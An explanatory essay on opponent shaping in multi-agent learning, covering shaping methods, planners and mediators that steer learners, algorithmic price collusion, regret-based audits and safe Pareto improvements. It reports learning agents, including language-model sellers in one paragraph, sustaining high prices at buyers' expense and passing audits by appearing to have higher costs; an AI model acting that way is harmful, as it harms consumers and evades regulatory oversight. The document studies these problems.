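In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), each of two agents adjusts the weight it gives the other's payoff. Agent 1 maximises its own payoff plus c₁ times agent 2's, and agent 2 maximises its own plus c₂ times agent 1's. A negative weight makes an agent competitive.

The first example is the tandem game, in which two riders facing opposite ways choose how hard to pedal, x and y. If both use the weight c, they settle at x + y = 1/(1 + c). The total is 1 when c = 0, as with naive riders, and falls to 0.5, the best total for the pair, when c = 1.

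One-sided goodwill is dangerous in this game for the rider who shows it. Suppose the first rider has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The first wants x + y to be 0.5 and the second wants it to be 1, so the first keeps easing off while the second keeps pedalling harder. Their total effort settles at 2/3 and their joint payoff at about 0.44, which is higher than the 0 that two selfish riders get. But the first rider's payoff falls without limit, while the second's rises without limit.

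Qiao and colleagues therefore make goodwill reciprocal. Each agent estimates from past changes how much the other's weight changes when its own changes, and accounts for that response when it updates. Qiao and colleagues show that the weights tend to settle where c₁ × c₂ = 1. The two objectives are then proportional to each other, a state they call maximisation of cooperation.

This guarantee does not rule out exploitation. Weights of 3 and 1/3 also multiply to 1, and with them both agents in the prisoner's dilemma would maximise the first player's payoff plus three times the second's. That total is 4 under mutual cooperation and 5 when the first player cooperates and the second defects, so both agents would prefer that the second exploit the first. The method also assumes that each agent can see the other's learning algorithm, payoffs and gradients.

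In the Advantage Alignment formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, the weight an agent gives to another agent's advantage also changes, because it depends on the first agent's own past gains. If only the current round counted, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma would start to favour cooperation when that weight passed 1/2.

### One training procedure, two goals

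*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses the same procedure for a selfish goal and for a designer's goal. It calls the shaper a "mechanism" and the learners "participants".

1. The participants start with random policies.
2. They improve their own payoffs step by step while the mechanism's policy stays fixed.
3. The mechanism changes its policy to raise its total score over all those steps, and new participants begin.

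In the first set of experiments, the mechanism maximised its own payoff in 12 two-player games, with 50 learning steps per participant. It matched the best alternative strategy in 11 games. In the prisoner's dilemma it beat every alternative, including tit-for-tat and LOLA. The comparison covers only the mechanism's payoff, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism taught cooperation faster or took a larger share.

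In the second set, four participants with unequal endowments decided how much to put into a common pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divided all of it among the participants. The mechanism's score was their average welfare. Under an equal split, a participant who contributes 1 gets back only 0.4, so keeping the money is better, but under a split proportional to contributions the same participant gets back 1.6.

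The trained mechanism produced higher welfare than either of these rules. The proportional rule already makes contributing worthwhile, so the mechanism's advantage probably came from helping participants learn faster, since they had only ten learning steps. The mechanism also did better than the alternatives in an experiment with 236 groups of four people. Many people dropped out, and the researchers removed 39% of the responses, which weakens that result somewhat.

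The mechanism in the pool game kept nothing for itself. A shaper that also plays for its own payoff has more to give up.

### Rewards and fines

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, gave the shaping role to a planner that doesn't play. After watching two learners move, it can add up to 3 points to each one's reward or take up to 3 away. The planner's learning rule is LOLA's shaping term with two changes. It counts the learners' joint payoff in place of the shaper's own, and the influence on their incentives comes from the added rewards. The direction of its update is

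Σᵢ ηᵢ · (∂V/∂yᵢ) · (∂²Pᵢ/∂p∂yᵢ)

where p is the planner's policy, yᵢ is learner i's policy, ηᵢ is that learner's step size, V is the joint payoff before the planner's additions, and Pᵢ is what learner i receives from the planner. The full objective also subtracts a small charge for the size of the additions.

In all three games, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The learners initially cooperated a quarter of the time. The first five rows show the probability of mutual cooperation at the end of training.

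| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after the planner stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner may only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner estimates gradients from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| Average additions per round, exact gradients | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
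| Average additions per round, estimated gradients | 3.31 | 2.65 | 4.89 |

Cooperation continued after the planner was no longer active only in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium. But even in the prisoner's dilemma, the total rewards and fines the planner gave out fell toward zero while it was active. At first the planner rewarded cooperation, which took few rewards because cooperation was rare. Once the learners mostly cooperated, punishing the rare defections took less intervention, so the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on the threat of a fine.

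With estimated gradients, the planner was much less efficient. In chicken, it gave out or took away 2.65 points per round, although full cooperation would have raised the joint payoff by only 0.56. A planner that had to fund its intervention from the players' gains would have run a deficit.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) has each agent learn a normal policy and a separate rule for giving rewards to other agents. The recipients update their policies on their total rewards and play again. The giver then adjusts its reward rule based on how its own payoff from the game changed, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave.

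Two such agents reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. When one faced an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself. With the payoffs used here, their joint payoff was about 1, compared with 2 under mutual cooperation. The learner may keep almost none of that joint payoff, because a reward slightly above 1 is enough to make it cooperate.

Selfish agents that could reward each other achieved a much higher joint payoff in a game where one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1, so that another can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary learners never solved it, while pairs of incentive-giving agents came close to the maximum joint payoff of 9. The split could hardly have been equal, though, because the researchers capped each reward an agent could give at 2. The agent at the lever could therefore end with at most 1, and the agent at the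 door kept at least 8.

### Payments that steer no-regret learners

The planner's success depended on how its learners updated. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the players have low regret. A mediator watches the players and tries to steer them to a chosen equilibrium by paying them, but it can't fine them.

In a stag hunt, the mediator pays anyone who hunts stag a small bonus α, plus 4 if the other player hunts hare.

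| Player's choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag, no payments | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt stag, with payments | 4 + α | 4 + α |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 1 |

Hunting stag is now better whatever the other player does, so two no-regret learners come to hunt stag almost always. The mediator then rarely has to pay the 4, and its remaining cost is α. A smaller α lowers this cost but gives the learners less reason to give up hare. With the best choice of α, both the average payment and the share of rounds in which the learners don't both hunt stag shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds.

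With payoffs between 0 and 1 and two players whose regret is √T, the guarantee shrinks slowly, from about 0.18 after a million rounds to 0.018 after ten billion. The average payment goes to zero, but the total keeps growing, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in general. In their counterexample, the mediator must spend more than half a point each time it disrupts a bad equilibrium. A budget of 100 therefore covers at most 200 disruptions, after which the players can return to the bad equilibrium permanently and still have low regret.

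The cost vanishes because the target is an equilibrium, so players who reach it have no reason to leave. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a mediator would have to pay each player at least 1 in every round, forever, to offset the gain from defecting. The planner in Baumann's experiments avoided these payments because it could threaten fines.

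Work from 2025 clarifies when a mediator can steer players and reduces what the mediator must know. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) considers a mediator that also has private information about whether an investment is good. The mediator can steer players to a dominant strategy with information alone. Some other targets require a constant payment in every round because information and vanishing payments are not enough. Giving players well-chosen information once before play starts speeds up convergence, but only by a constant factor.

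*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the payer knows the players' payoffs. The principal first learns those payoffs by experimenting with payments and then steers the players. It may keep paying permanently if the result is worth more than the payments. For example, a principal that gained 3 per round from mutual cooperation could pay the two players 1 each and keep 1. Over T rounds, the principal's average result falls short of the best achievable by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4).

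*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends steering to mean-field games, which model very large populations in which each agent responds to the population's average behaviour. Its steering method pays more in total than a baseline strategy because it doesn't know the game, but the excess per round becomes negligible. The baseline's own payments may still be large.

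None of these methods requires the payer to be benevolent. The principal's goal can be the players' welfare or its own revenue.

### Objections to a welfare objective

A shaper can't weigh a learner's payoffs without knowing them, and it can infer only some of them from the learner's behaviour. In the 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues, the principal searches for the payments that make the learner's total reward as low as possible. The search settles on payments that exactly cancel the learner's preferences among its own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the principal would discover that cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1. It would not discover that the learner gains 2 when the other player cooperates, because that gain is the same whichever action the learner picks and so doesn't affect its choice. Yet the λ threshold depends on that gain. The principal can infer more when the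 learner chooses among conditional strategies, because the learner's choices then affect how often the other player cooperates.

Payoffs may not be comparable even when they are known. If the learner's designer multiplies its rewards by ten, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/20, although nothing in the game has changed. The learner's owner can also manipulate the shaper by overstating the learner's payoffs. If the shaper has λ = 1, tripling the reported payoffs raises the effective weight to 3, and the shaper then prefers to let the learner exploit it. Payments in a common currency help with the scale if money is worth about the same to both sides.

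The sum of payoffs can also rise or stay the same while one agent loses. In the tandem game, one rider's goodwill raised the joint payoff but ruined that rider. In the pool game, moving money from the poorest participant to the richest leaves average welfare unchanged. An objective that rewards evenly shared gains, such as the Nash product, would reflect both losses, but it needs a baseline from which to measure gains.

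Whoever profits from the shaper may not want to adopt such an objective. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising λ from 0 to above 1/2 cuts the shaper's own payoff by about a third, from nearly 1.5 to 1. Yang and colleagues argued against a shared global reward partly because self-interested parties may not accept one. Their alternative keeps every agent selfish, and they acknowledge that preventing an agent from using incentives to exploit others remains an open problem.

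The objection is weaker when the shaper's owner has no stake in the split. A marketplace that takes the same percentage of both sides' earnings already profits most when their joint payoff is highest, so setting λ = 1 costs it nothing. It would still have no financial reason to care which side got the larger share.

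## Sellers who shape each other and the buyers who pay

Two sellers who stop undercutting each other are cooperating, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. The joint payoff includes only the players' payoffs, so a shaper that raises it may be creating value or taking it from people outside the game. How buyers fare depends partly on whether the sellers compete by choosing quantities or prices.

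### Leading in quantities and in prices

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, have no costs, and each choose how much to sell, q₁ and q₂. The price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, so seller 2's best reply is (1 − q₁)/2. Without shaping, each sells 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now suppose seller 1 is a shaper and seller 2 is a learner that settles on its best reply. The shaper sells 1/2, the learner cuts back to 1/4, and the price falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The shaper's profit rises to 1/8 and the learner's falls to 1/16. Their joint profit falls from 2/9 to 3/16, but consumer surplus (what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid) rises from 2/9 to 9/32.

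In the second market, the products differ a little, so a seller that charges more keeps some of its customers. Each seller sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. The learner's best reply to a price p₁ is 1/2 + p₁/4. Without shaping, both charge 2/3 and earn 4/9, or 0.444. A shaper raises its price to 5/7, or 0.714, and the learner raises its own by less, to 0.679. The shaper then earns 0.446 and the learner 0.460, so both gain. Buyers lose 0.039, about twice the sellers' combined gain.

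In both markets, the shaper wants the learner to compete less hard, by selling less in the quantity game or charging more in the price game. Near the unshaped outcome, a small change in the shaper's own action costs it almost no profit, because that action was already its best reply, so the best direction to move depends on how the learner responds. In the quantity game, the learner's best reply falls by half a unit for each unit the shaper adds, so the shaper has to sell more. In the price game, the learner's best reply rises by a quarter of any increase in the shaper's price, so the shaper has to charge more. Economists call the quantities strategic substitutes and the prices strategic complements.

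LOLA's shaping term pushes in the same directions. It is ηq₁ in the quantity game, which raises output, and ηp₁/4 in the price game, which raises the price, where η is the learner's step size. The table also shows the outcomes when both sellers use LOLA with η = 0.5, and when they instead agree to maximise their joint profit.

| Market | Outcome | Sellers' profits | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
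|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | No shaping | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Quantities | One seller leads | 0.125, 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| Quantities | Both use LOLA | 0.080, 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| Quantities | Full agreement | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Prices | No shaping | 0.444, 0.444 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Prices | One seller leads | 0.446, 0.460 | 0.907 | 0.850 |
| Prices | Both use LOLA | 0.463, 0.463 | 0.926 | 0.810 |
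| Prices | Full agreement | 0.500, 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Two shapers who compete in quantities hurt each other, much like the riders in the tandem game, and buyers benefit. Two shapers who compete in prices both gain, and buyers lose more than they do with a single leader. In both markets, buyers fare worst when the sellers agree. A shaper that maximised the sum of the two sellers' profits (λ = 1) would aim for this outcome, so a welfare objective that leaves out the buyers is worse for them than a selfish one.

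### People leading algorithms

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people would find the leader's strategy in a quantity game without being told. More than 600 people each played 40 rounds against one of five learning algorithms. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score table, and 50 played in a laboratory for money. The price was 109 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium each side sells 36 and earns 1,296 per round. A leader that sells 54 earns 1,458, and its follower earns 729.

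People sold 48 units per round on average and the algorithms 34. At those averages the price is about 27, compared with 37 in equilibrium, so buyers would have gained. Some people plainly led. Among those facing an algorithm that always played its best reply to the previous round, 19% of first-time players and 32% of returning players sold at least 50 units in nearly every round.

By repeating a cycle of four quantities, one player did better than a leader can. The table omits the random noise the researchers added to the algorithm's choices.

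| Round of the cycle | Person sells | Algorithm sells | Price | Person's profit | Algorithm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 33 | 0 | −108 | −33 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 39 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 3 | 54 | 19 | 36 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 4 | 42 | 27 | 40 | 1,638 | 1,053 |
| Average | | | | 1,520 | 421 |

The player floods the market in the first round, which drives the algorithm out in the second, and then profits for three rounds while the algorithm comes back. The best possible cycle earns 1,522. The player said of this method that they "tried to trick him" after one game and "tricked him" after another.

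The only algorithm that people couldn't exploit was one that copied whichever quantity had earned more in the previous round. While the price is above cost, the seller with the larger output earns more, so this algorithm matched every increase in its rival's output. In the internet games, people sold 46 units against it and it sold 48, which implies a price of about 14. Both sides earned little, though the algorithm earned slightly more than the people did. It still earned far less than an exploited follower would have, and the buyers got the difference.

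People seem to compete harder with programs than with each other. In an earlier experiment with a similar market, human pairs sold about 9% less than the equilibrium quantity, which is mildly collusive. The people facing algorithms sold 33% more than the equilibrium quantity, or 17% more in the paid laboratory sessions. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about being fair to other people or may expect them to retaliate, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

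### High prices without threats

People usually worry that pricing algorithms will learn to punish each other for cutting prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes experiments in which Q-learners that remembered one round learned a kind of tit-for-tat that kept prices high, without being programmed to. Many economists reserve "collusion" for such schemes of reward and punishment. In their view, high prices without threats must mean that some seller is failing to maximise profit.

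*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost them nothing to buyers who will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets all the sales. Competition should push the price almost to 0. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the second looks for the most profitable response to it.

Suppose the second seller draws its price at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale whenever the rival's price is higher, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. Its best price is 1/2, which earns it 1/4. The rival makes the sale when its own price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. Buyers pay 3/8 on average. The rival can't use its prices as a threat, because they don't depend on what the learner does, but they are high often enough that the learner would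 earn less by undercutting all of them.

The rival can do better with a different distribution, in which it charges more than p with probability 0.37/p for every p between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range, and a tiny extra probability near the top makes it prefer a price close to 1. The rival undercuts it 63% of the time, at an average price of 0.58, so the rival also earns 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74. In general, if the learner's guaranteed profit is c, the rival earns c × ln(1/c), which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figures numerically for up to 200 price levels.

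They also prove that the learner shares in the gains from any rival that does well. If the rival averages c per round, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a share c/2 of the rounds. The learner would therefore have earned at least c²/8 per round by charging c/2 throughout, even if it had tied in all of those rounds, and a no-regret learner does about as well. The guarantee is weak, only 0.017 when c is 0.37, but it means the rival can't keep all of the profit from high prices.

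Eliminating swap regret doesn't help the buyers. A learner with no swap regret limits its rival to the rival's Stackelberg value, which the rival reaches by playing one fixed distribution of prices. The learner best-responds to that distribution, so in the long run neither seller can gain by switching to another algorithm. The property that protects the learner from manipulation therefore also helps keep the price high. Since demand is fixed in this model, the sellers gain exactly what the buyers lose.

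If both sellers instead use mean-based no-regret algorithms, prices become competitive. The number of rounds the proof requires grows like k^(3k), where k is the number of price levels. With 20 levels that is about 10^78 rounds, though actual convergence may be much faster.

Some sellers built on language models have reached high prices in a related way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), one seller sometimes held a high price for long periods while its rival undercut it and took nearly all the sales. It then lowered its price for a while to win customers, but kept its margin above the competitive level. The results come from few runs, so they are better evidence that this happens than of how often.

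### Testing sellers for regret

US law has traditionally treated high prices as illegal collusion only when the sellers communicated. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists the main proposals for addressing high prices reached without communication, including inspecting the code of pricing algorithms, testing their output, and restricting the data they use.

A test that looks only for punishment of price cuts would miss some cases in which sellers learn to charge higher prices. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomised whether Q-learning sellers kept the same rival and whether they could see its prices. Sellers that kept the same rival charged more even when its prices were hidden, so they couldn't have been detecting and punishing price cuts. A check for whether a seller could have profited by changing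 its price flagged most of these cases, but the researchers added this check after seeing the data.

Regret tests rely on the same check. The review proposes counting a seller as competitive if its swap regret shrinks to zero. An auditor can estimate that regret from sales data without seeing the source code, and any seller can pass by choosing a suitable algorithm, whatever its rivals do.

By this definition, a price leader is not competitive but the learner that best-responds to it is. The rival that charged random prices would also be non-competitive, because it earned 0.37 when it could have earned nearly 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner. It had a good reason not to undercut, since the learner would have lowered its own price in response. The review notes that such a leader looks the same as a seller who posts a high price without understanding the market, and it counts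 both as non-competitive without deciding whether either is colluding.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based rival into charging high prices for a constant share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, but both have vanishing external regret, so a regulator that tested only for external regret would pass them both.

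Even a swap-regret test can misjudge how much buyers lose. In the price game above, the leader earned 0.446 and could have earned 0.448 by best-responding to the learner's price. Its regret is therefore only 0.002 per round, while buyers lose 0.039. The quantity leader's regret is 0.016, about eight times as large, although its shaping lowers the price. The test measures how far a seller is from its best reply, and a seller can depart from that reply in a direction that helps buyers.

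Catching a price leader like this one requires a very low tolerance for regret, and in the review's theorem, halving that tolerance quadruples the number of rounds needed. With ten price levels, each charged at least 1% of the time, and a tolerance of 5% of the highest price, the bound is hundreds of millions of rounds, ignoring constant factors. Hartline and colleagues' refined test no longer requires sellers to try every price, and a real audit might need far less data than the bound, but small sellers may never generate enough.

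Sellers can also pass an audit by appearing to have higher costs than they do. Suppose both sellers in the price game charge 1, the price that maximises their joint profit. If they have no costs, each could earn more by charging 0.75. But if each unit cost them 0.5, a price of 1 would be the best reply, and their regret would be zero. An auditor who knows only that costs lie between 0 and 0.5 has to pass them. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learners that charged high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs precisely and passed when the range of plausible costs was wide. They conclude that regulators would sometimes have to investigate what costs are reasonable in an industry.

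The alternative is to restrict information. California and New York passed laws on algorithmic pricing in 2025 that try to suppress implicit communication between sellers' algorithms, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such rules can exclude algorithms that compete. Players who learn with no swap regret can produce a history of play containing information that helps each of them choose better than any fixed action would. The paper proves that, for a broad class of opponents' algorithms, there are games in which this always happens. Those games were constructed for the proof, so the theorem rules out a blanket ban on valuable information but doesn't show that the information sellers exchange in ordinary markets is harmless to buyers.

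## Holding a stronger agent to influence that benefits the weaker learner

The audits that Hartline and colleagues propose protect buyers, who are outside the sellers' game. A rule could also protect the learner inside the game by letting a shaper influence the learner only toward Pareto improvements. How much this protects the learner depends on the baseline the rule sets for measuring improvement.

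### A floor under the learner's payoff

Suppose a rule requires that a learner in the prisoner's dilemma receive an average payoff of at least b. If the learner always cooperates, each defection by the shaper raises the shaper's payoff by 1 and lowers the learner's by 2. The shaper therefore does best by defecting in (1 − b)/2 of the rounds, which gives it an average payoff of 1.5 − b/2.

| Floor | Shaper defects | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
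|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mutual defection) | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 (two players choosing by coin toss) | 25% | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 (mutual cooperation) | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A payoff floor of 0 adds little, because a learner that earns less than 0 can already do better by defecting. It only helps a learner that adapts too slowly to defect, like the one that averaged −0.14 against M-FOS. A floor of 1 rules out extortion.

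The floor can also be too high. The learner can average more than 1 only if it sometimes defects while the shaper cooperates, and at a floor of 1.5 the shaper earns nothing. With a higher floor, the shaper does better by never cooperating, which leaves the learner with 0.

The rule also has to specify the period over which the learner's payoff is averaged. In the free-fall contract, the worker gains 100 in the first half of the game and loses it in the second, so its average over the whole game never falls below 0. A floor applied to each half separately would rule out the unpaid period, in which the worker loses 1/6 per round. But a floor applied to every round would also rule out tit-for-tat, since a learner that returns to cooperation after defecting gets −1 while the shaper retaliates.

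The rule could require that the learner get a minimum share of the surplus over mutual defection, instead of setting a floor. A required share of 40% limits the shaper to defecting in one round out of eight, with payoffs of 1.125 and 0.75. A required share of 50% leads to payoffs of (1, 1), so this rule can be strict even with a low baseline. However, it needs both agents' payoffs to be on a common scale. If the learner's designer had multiplied its rewards by ten, an extortioner with a factor of 3 would appear to leave the learner 77% of the surplus.

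### Estimating what would have happened

Once a shaper has influenced a learner, nobody can observe how that learner would have done without the shaper. But in the laboratory, researchers can train many copies of the learner with other partners. The table gives the learner's average score in Khan and colleagues' coin game experiments, over 100 runs with each partner.

| Learner's partner | Learner's score |
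|---|---|
| Naive learner, trained alongside it | 0.26 |
| Naive learner, trained beforehand | −0.30 |
| SHAPER | −3.35 |
| Good Shepherd | −4.17 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 2.27 |
| M-FOS, trained with reinforcement learning | −0.23 |

Compared with either naive baseline, SHAPER and Good Shepherd harmed the learner, while the M-FOS agent trained with evolution strategies helped it. The other M-FOS agent benefited the learner compared with an experienced naive partner, but not compared with an inexperienced one. Its learners' scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.52, so a single learner could not tell whether it had lost because of shaping or bad luck.

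Outside the laboratory, a platform could leave a random tenth of learners unshaped and compare the two groups' average payoffs. Someone other than the shaper would have to choose the policy that the unshaped learners face, because a shaper that chose "always defect" would be bound only by a floor of 0. The comparison also fails if shaping changes the whole market, because the unshaped learners then face different prices or partners too.

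The learner's payoffs may be uncertain as well. Suppose the shaper's cooperation is worth 2 to the learner, but the learner's cost of cooperating is between 1 and 1.5. To keep every such learner's payoff at 0 or above, the shaper can defect in only a quarter of the rounds instead of half. It then earns 1.25, a learner with a cost of 1.5 gets 0, and a learner with a cost of 1 gets 0.5.

If the rule relies on the learner's own report, a learner with a cost of 1 can claim a cost just under 2 and get nearly 1. If it claims more than 2, no deal appears to benefit it, so the rule doesn't let the shaper trade cooperation with it.

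### Fixed and disclosed strategies

Regulating the shaper's conduct instead of the learner's payoff avoids the need to estimate a baseline. For example, a rule could require the shaper to keep one strategy throughout. The shaper then couldn't alternate between tit-for-tat and defection, or pay a worker well at first and nothing later. A learner with enough time to adapt would get at least its security level. However, the rule would still allow a fixed extortion strategy, and it would prohibit the ten-level free-fall contract, which gives the worker an average payoff of 1 instead of 0.

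Some promises are easy to check from a record of play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach is visible afterwards, such as "disarmament", a promise not to use certain actions. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma promises never to defect after mutual cooperation, a single such defection shows that the promise was broken. A promise to cooperate 80% of the time is harder to check, because telling 80% from 70% takes roughly a hundred rounds.

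Another rule could require the shaper to disclose its strategy before the learner responds. When Lu and colleagues tested a learner that could see M-FOS's next policy, the learner avoided the worst losses but still ended up with an extortionate split.

Disclosure can also help agents cooperate. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, two players can each submit the instruction "if the other's instruction is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both then cooperate, and neither gains by changing its instruction. But disclosure also makes threats more believable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparent decision algorithms might make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. In chicken, a driver whose published program always goes straight leaves the other driver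 with a payoff of 1.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) avoids the baseline problem differently. In its example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or give it up. Each commission will raise an army, because a country without one loses to a country with one. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight.

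The parliaments could instead agree that neither commission may raise an army, and tell the commissions to treat a clash of demands as if it still meant war.

| Commissions' choices | Result with armies | Result without armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
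| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash no longer causes a war. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that is certain to give every player at least as much as the original game would have. The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs.

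An ordinary agreement requires the players to agree on what would happen without it. In chicken, tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each driver, but a driver who expects to win 3 will refuse. Drivers also have a reason to claim they expect to win even if they don't. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require anyone to state an expectation, because it replaces every possible outcome with one that is at least as good for both players.

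But the replacement doesn't make the game fairer. A country whose commission always backs down gets 0 with or without armies. The baseline is the default outcome, including any advantage the stronger agent has.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also allows payments between the players. In its version of chicken, the second driver has a third option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver never concedes by default, because swerving always gives that driver more. The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and commit in advance to what they will do and pay for each pair of answers. The last column below shows a different agreement that meets the same definition.

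| Drivers' written choices | Original game | Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement | An agreement that favours the first driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −7, −9 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 1 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |

Under their agreement, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 out of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash five times in twelve and otherwise swerve, for an average of −2 each. Only the driver who yields gains from this agreement, by 2. Under the agreement in the last column, the first driver always gains 2 and the second gains nothing. Both agreements are safe, so a stronger agent that can dictate the terms can keep the entire gain.

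In the chicken game from the other examples, no such agreement exists even with payments. The drivers can never get more than 4 in total, and they already get 4 when one goes straight and the other swerves, so each driver's payoffs of 3 and 1 must stay the same. A change of scale that leaves two payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the −5 for a crash.

An outsider can remove this obstacle by taking on the risk. For example, the drivers could sell a contract that pays 14 if both write "straight". An outsider who thinks this will happen one time in ten would pay up to 1.4 for it. If both do write "straight", they actually swerve, get 2 each and pay the outsider 7 each, which leaves them at −5 as before. If they sell the contract for 1.4 and split the money, each driver is 0.7 better off in every outcome, and only the outsider has to forecast what they will write. Sauerberg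 and Oesterheld show that contracts of this kind work in nearly every game that is not constant-sum.

Learners that adapt by trial and error may not play isomorphic games the same way. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement, payoff differences are half as large as in the original game. A naive learner with a fixed step size therefore learns half as fast, which may change who yields. Its owner could correct this by doubling its rewards.

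Most of these agreements bind both players, but some bind only one. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots share a resource. The first is tempted to steal it, so the second restricts access, which leaves both worse off. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust the robot's goals so that it chooses between its projects as before. The second robot then stops restricting access, and both owners gain. A regulator with power over only the stronger agent could impose a rule like this.

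Safe Pareto improvements can also take the form of renegotiation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs first compute what they would have done by default. If the result is wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both players.

A platform could make such replacements itself. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a mediator that players can hand their chosen actions to. It guarantees players who do this more than they would have got if none of them had. In two-player games, handing over an action is never worse than taking it directly. But if the stronger driver submits "straight" and the weaker one "swerve", the mediator can't make both better off than they are at (3, 1).

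### Auditing the learner's record

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed a statistical test for pricing algorithms, and an auditor could apply the same kind of test to the learner's record. If a shaper has earned much more than its Stackelberg value, that record must contain swap regret. In the three-action game, the learner's regret was 0.495 per round.

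Harsh terms that never change produce no swap regret for an auditor to detect. A driver who always swerves for an opponent who always goes straight has no swap regret and gets a payoff of 1. An extorted learner also has none if the auditor compares whole strategies, because cooperating is its best response. Comparing single moves would not solve the problem, because a learner in mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat would then show a regret of 1 per round.

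The record also contains little information about options the learner never tried. In their refined test, Hartline and colleagues assume the highest regret compatible with the data. Applied to shaping, the test would require the shaper to show that the learner had no better option, even among those it hadn't tried. The shaper would then have a reason to let the learner explore. Because the test evaluates a particular run rather than the algorithm in general, it could also catch an agent that learned to exploit others without anyone intending it.

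The table applies four rules to earlier examples. The shaper's payoff is listed first. In the last row, the baseline is the best fixed contract, which gives the employer a payoff of 1 and the worker 0.

| Shaper's behaviour | Payoffs | Learner at or above baseline | Learner gets at least 40% of the surplus | One fixed strategy | Low swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
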